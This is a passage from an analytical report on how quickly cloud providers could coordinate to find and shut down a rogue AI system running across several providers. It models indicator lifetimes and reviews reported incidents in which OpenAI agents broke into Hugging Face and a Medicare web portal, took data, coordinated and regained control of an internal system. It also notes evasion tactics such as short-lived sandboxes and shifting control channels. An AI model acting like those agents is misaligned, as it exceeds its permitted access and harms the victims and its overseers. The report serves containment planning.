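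A might prefer to ask one provider at a time, so that fewer companies see a customer's details. Suppose each provider takes six hours to search and reply. Asking B, C and D in turn takes 18 hours, and the indicator has a 47% chance of lasting until D has finished. If A asks all three at once, they all finish after six hours, and the indicator has a 78% chance of lasting that long.

If one key opens all the machines, the chance that it works at all three providers is also 78%. If the machines at each provider change their keys independently, the chance that all three keys last six hours is 47%.

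A faster search still misses any provider that A cannot reach. If each of the three providers has an independent 90% chance of belonging to the sharing scheme, there is a 73% chance that the scheme covers all three. If each has a 50% chance, that figure falls to 12.5%. The table combines these probabilities with the six-hour search for a system that uses one key everywhere.

| | Each provider is a member with 90% probability | Each provider is a member with 50% probability |
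|---|---|---|
| All three asked in turn | 34% | 6% |
| All three asked at once | 57% | 10% |
| Search takes no time at all | 73% | 12.5% |

When half of the providers are outside the scheme, even an instant search usually misses part of the system. Such a group would gain more from recruiting providers than from connecting its software.

### What would break the model

The results depend heavily on R. If the system never replaces its keys and they last 30 days on average, a key has an 88% chance of surviving the 88 hours of the manual search, and A could almost do without the preparation. If an address lasts one hour on average, it has only about a 0.2% chance of surviving even the six-hour search. Each of A's four kinds of indicator should have its own R, which A would have to estimate from its own records.

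Indicators may fail at predictable times rather than at random. If a system rebuilds its container image every midnight, the old digest can't identify machines started after that. The formula also doesn't account for an opponent who reacts, so it's probably too optimistic about the hours after the first provider acts.

It is too pessimistic about stored records, which can lead B to the right account even after a machine has stopped using an address.

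Membership in the scheme is also unlikely to be independent of where the system runs. A system that needs to rent machines without passing strict checks will probably end up at the companies that check least, and those companies may also be the least likely to join. Even if the scheme included 90% of all providers, the chance of covering all three could then be well below 73%. The system could also spread to more than three providers during the search. At the pace of Air and colleagues' chain, it could make ten more copies in the nine hours of the prepared search, some perhaps at companies that were not involved when A sent its first message.

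### The Hugging Face attack, July 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests, the two companies each investigated one half of the same AI system's activity. Neither knew at first that the other was involved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face and take data |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system attacked it |
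| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI identifies its own agents |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using the family of internal models involved |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version from that family and shuts it down |

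The match came a week after the attack ended and four days after the announcement, but the comparison was quick. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The two companies had therefore separately found three kinds of matching evidence.

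The two companies had been in touch three days earlier without making the connection. Hugging Face's announcement described the attack in general terms and listed no addresses, account names or hashes that others could search for. OpenAI asked only about its own data, since it had no reason yet to suspect its own agents. If the announcement had included the name of the storage account, OpenAI could have searched for it on July 16, though it might still have found nothing until it knew which of its systems to search.

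Even a search on the day of the announcement would have been too late to stop the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices and report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part and that their activity peaked on July 11. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the next morning, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified.

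Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion in the week of its announcement. July 11 and 12 were a weekend, so a nine-hour search that started on Monday would also have missed the peak. But it might have prevented a later incident on July 19, when agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to take control of an internal system again.

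OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27 its monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which the staff on call linked to a cybersecurity test, but they advised that the test could continue. On July 5 they found that somebody had taken over an internal server. They shut it down, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize how important the communication between the agents was. The time budget for A's search starts when A knows what it has found, which took weeks in this case.

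OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has installed since then would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response or its plans, so most public information about the response comes from OpenAI.

The case also suggests that some indicators last much longer than others. Hugging Face describes the attackers' machines as a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with control channels that kept moving between public services. An address from such a machine could be useless within the hour. The agents used the storage account from July 9 to 13, but its name still connected the two investigations on July 20. In the model, an indicator with an average life of 24 hours has less than a one in a thousand chance of lasting a week. The account name lasted that long because both companies were matching it against saved evidence, which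 didn't require the agents to still be using it.

A search across clouds would be harder than this one. OpenAI owned the machines and the models, so it could stop everything without asking a customer or reading a contract. Hugging Face was a victim and had good reason to share what it knew, while B might be making money from the system. Each company also had only one other company to identify. But a system that kept running would give the providers more time than these companies had, because most of the agents here stopped when their tests ended.

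Shutting everything down took longer than finding the match. OpenAI took three days to report that it had stopped the work involving these models, and on the ninth day it turned off a version it had missed. This happened within one company that had full access to its own records.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Services Australia's website for Medicare statistics. The Australian government was not told until September 10. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual figure for the delay, but it was already early morning on June 19 in eastern Australia, so the delay is 83 days if both dates are in local time.

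| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody opening it | Almost 36 hours |
| From opening it to taking the website offline | About 100 hours |

OpenAI found the Medicare web portal break-in only when it reviewed its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered billions of test and training runs, and OpenAI had recorded the Medicare case by August 12.

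The 29 days between the record and the email are the closest we have to a measured time for the "clear" step, and they make the manual version's 24 hours seem optimistic. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done. It also had many other cases to review, and the agent's visit was long over, so it had less reason to hurry than A would. According to Australia's prime minister, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's procedures had not been good enough.

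OpenAI then sent its message to a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the mailbox attracted hoaxes. The mailbox was probably much like the abuse mailbox where A's message might land. The agency's staff saw the email at 2:12 p.m. on a Friday and began checking the flaw on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed it with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them, and had the website offline by 6 p.m. They rated the impact as low.

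In the Hugging Face case, the two companies confirmed their match on the day they compared evidence. The Australian case moved more slowly. On September 17, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for September 22, although Services Australia and OpenAI spoke before then. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in on September 19, nine days after the email. The website had already been offline for four days, so informing senior people did not delay the technical response. B could likewise let its investigators isolate a machine before its executives are briefed.

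Services Australia had an easier job than B would. The email identified the website with the flaw, so the agency did not have to search millions of accounts. No attack was still running, and the agency could switch off its own website without harming a customer's business. If the email had warned of an attack in progress, the staff might well have worked through the weekend. The five and a half days from email to shutdown therefore don't reliably predict how long a cloud provider would take, but they show how slowly an emailed warning can move through an organization when nobody phones as well.

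Other AI incidents have taken about as long to become public. The security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an AI agent caused harm that its operator did not intend. The median time from the agent's first action to a disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. This is a vendor's count, and it can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed. The median also measures the time to public disclosure, which companies often delay until they have repaired the flaw. A company could share an SSH key with its rivals on the first day and still wait two months to announce the incident publicly.

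### Removal times at hosting companies

The largest set of figures on how fast hosting companies respond to outsiders comes from INHOPE, an association of 57 hotlines in 52 countries that take reports of child sexual abuse material. A hotline checks the reported picture or video, works out where it is hosted and notifies the hosting company or the police. If the material is hosted in another country, the hotline can pass the report to the hotline there through a shared database.

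INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* gives these times:

| | Within one day | After more than seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines notified the hosting company | 76% | Not stated |
| Hotlines notified the police | 53% | 23% |
| The material came down | 10% | 69% |

The other 21% of removals took between two and seven days. The three removal shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out anything still online.

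Sending the message was quick, unlike in the Medicare case. Most of the delay came after the hosting company had the report. This is discouraging for A, because the hotlines' reports give the exact web address of an illegal picture or video, while A would be asking B to search for something and then judge what it is.

The large clouds are probably faster than these figures suggest. INHOPE links slower reporting to police with forums, which accounted for 62% of the reports in 2025, and with places where hosting companies don't cooperate. A company that ignores reports of child abuse is unlikely to join a scheme for sharing threat indicators. INHOPE also warns that its members log the times by hand and treat this as a low priority, so the true times may be shorter. The hotlines also handled far more material than A's rivals would, exchanging about 4.8 million records in 2025, up from about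 1.1 million the year before.

INHOPE says a hotline in the same country cuts removal times from as many as 41 days to as few as 1.4. Those figures are the extremes of a range, so they don't give the average effect, and countries with hotlines may also have better laws and more helpful companies. Still, a hosting company plausibly answers faster when somebody it knows asks in its own language and under its own law. For A, the equivalent would be a contact at each provider who already knows A's investigators. If D is a small GPU cloud in a country where A knows nobody, D's eight machines could easily keep running for weeks after B and C have shut down theirs.
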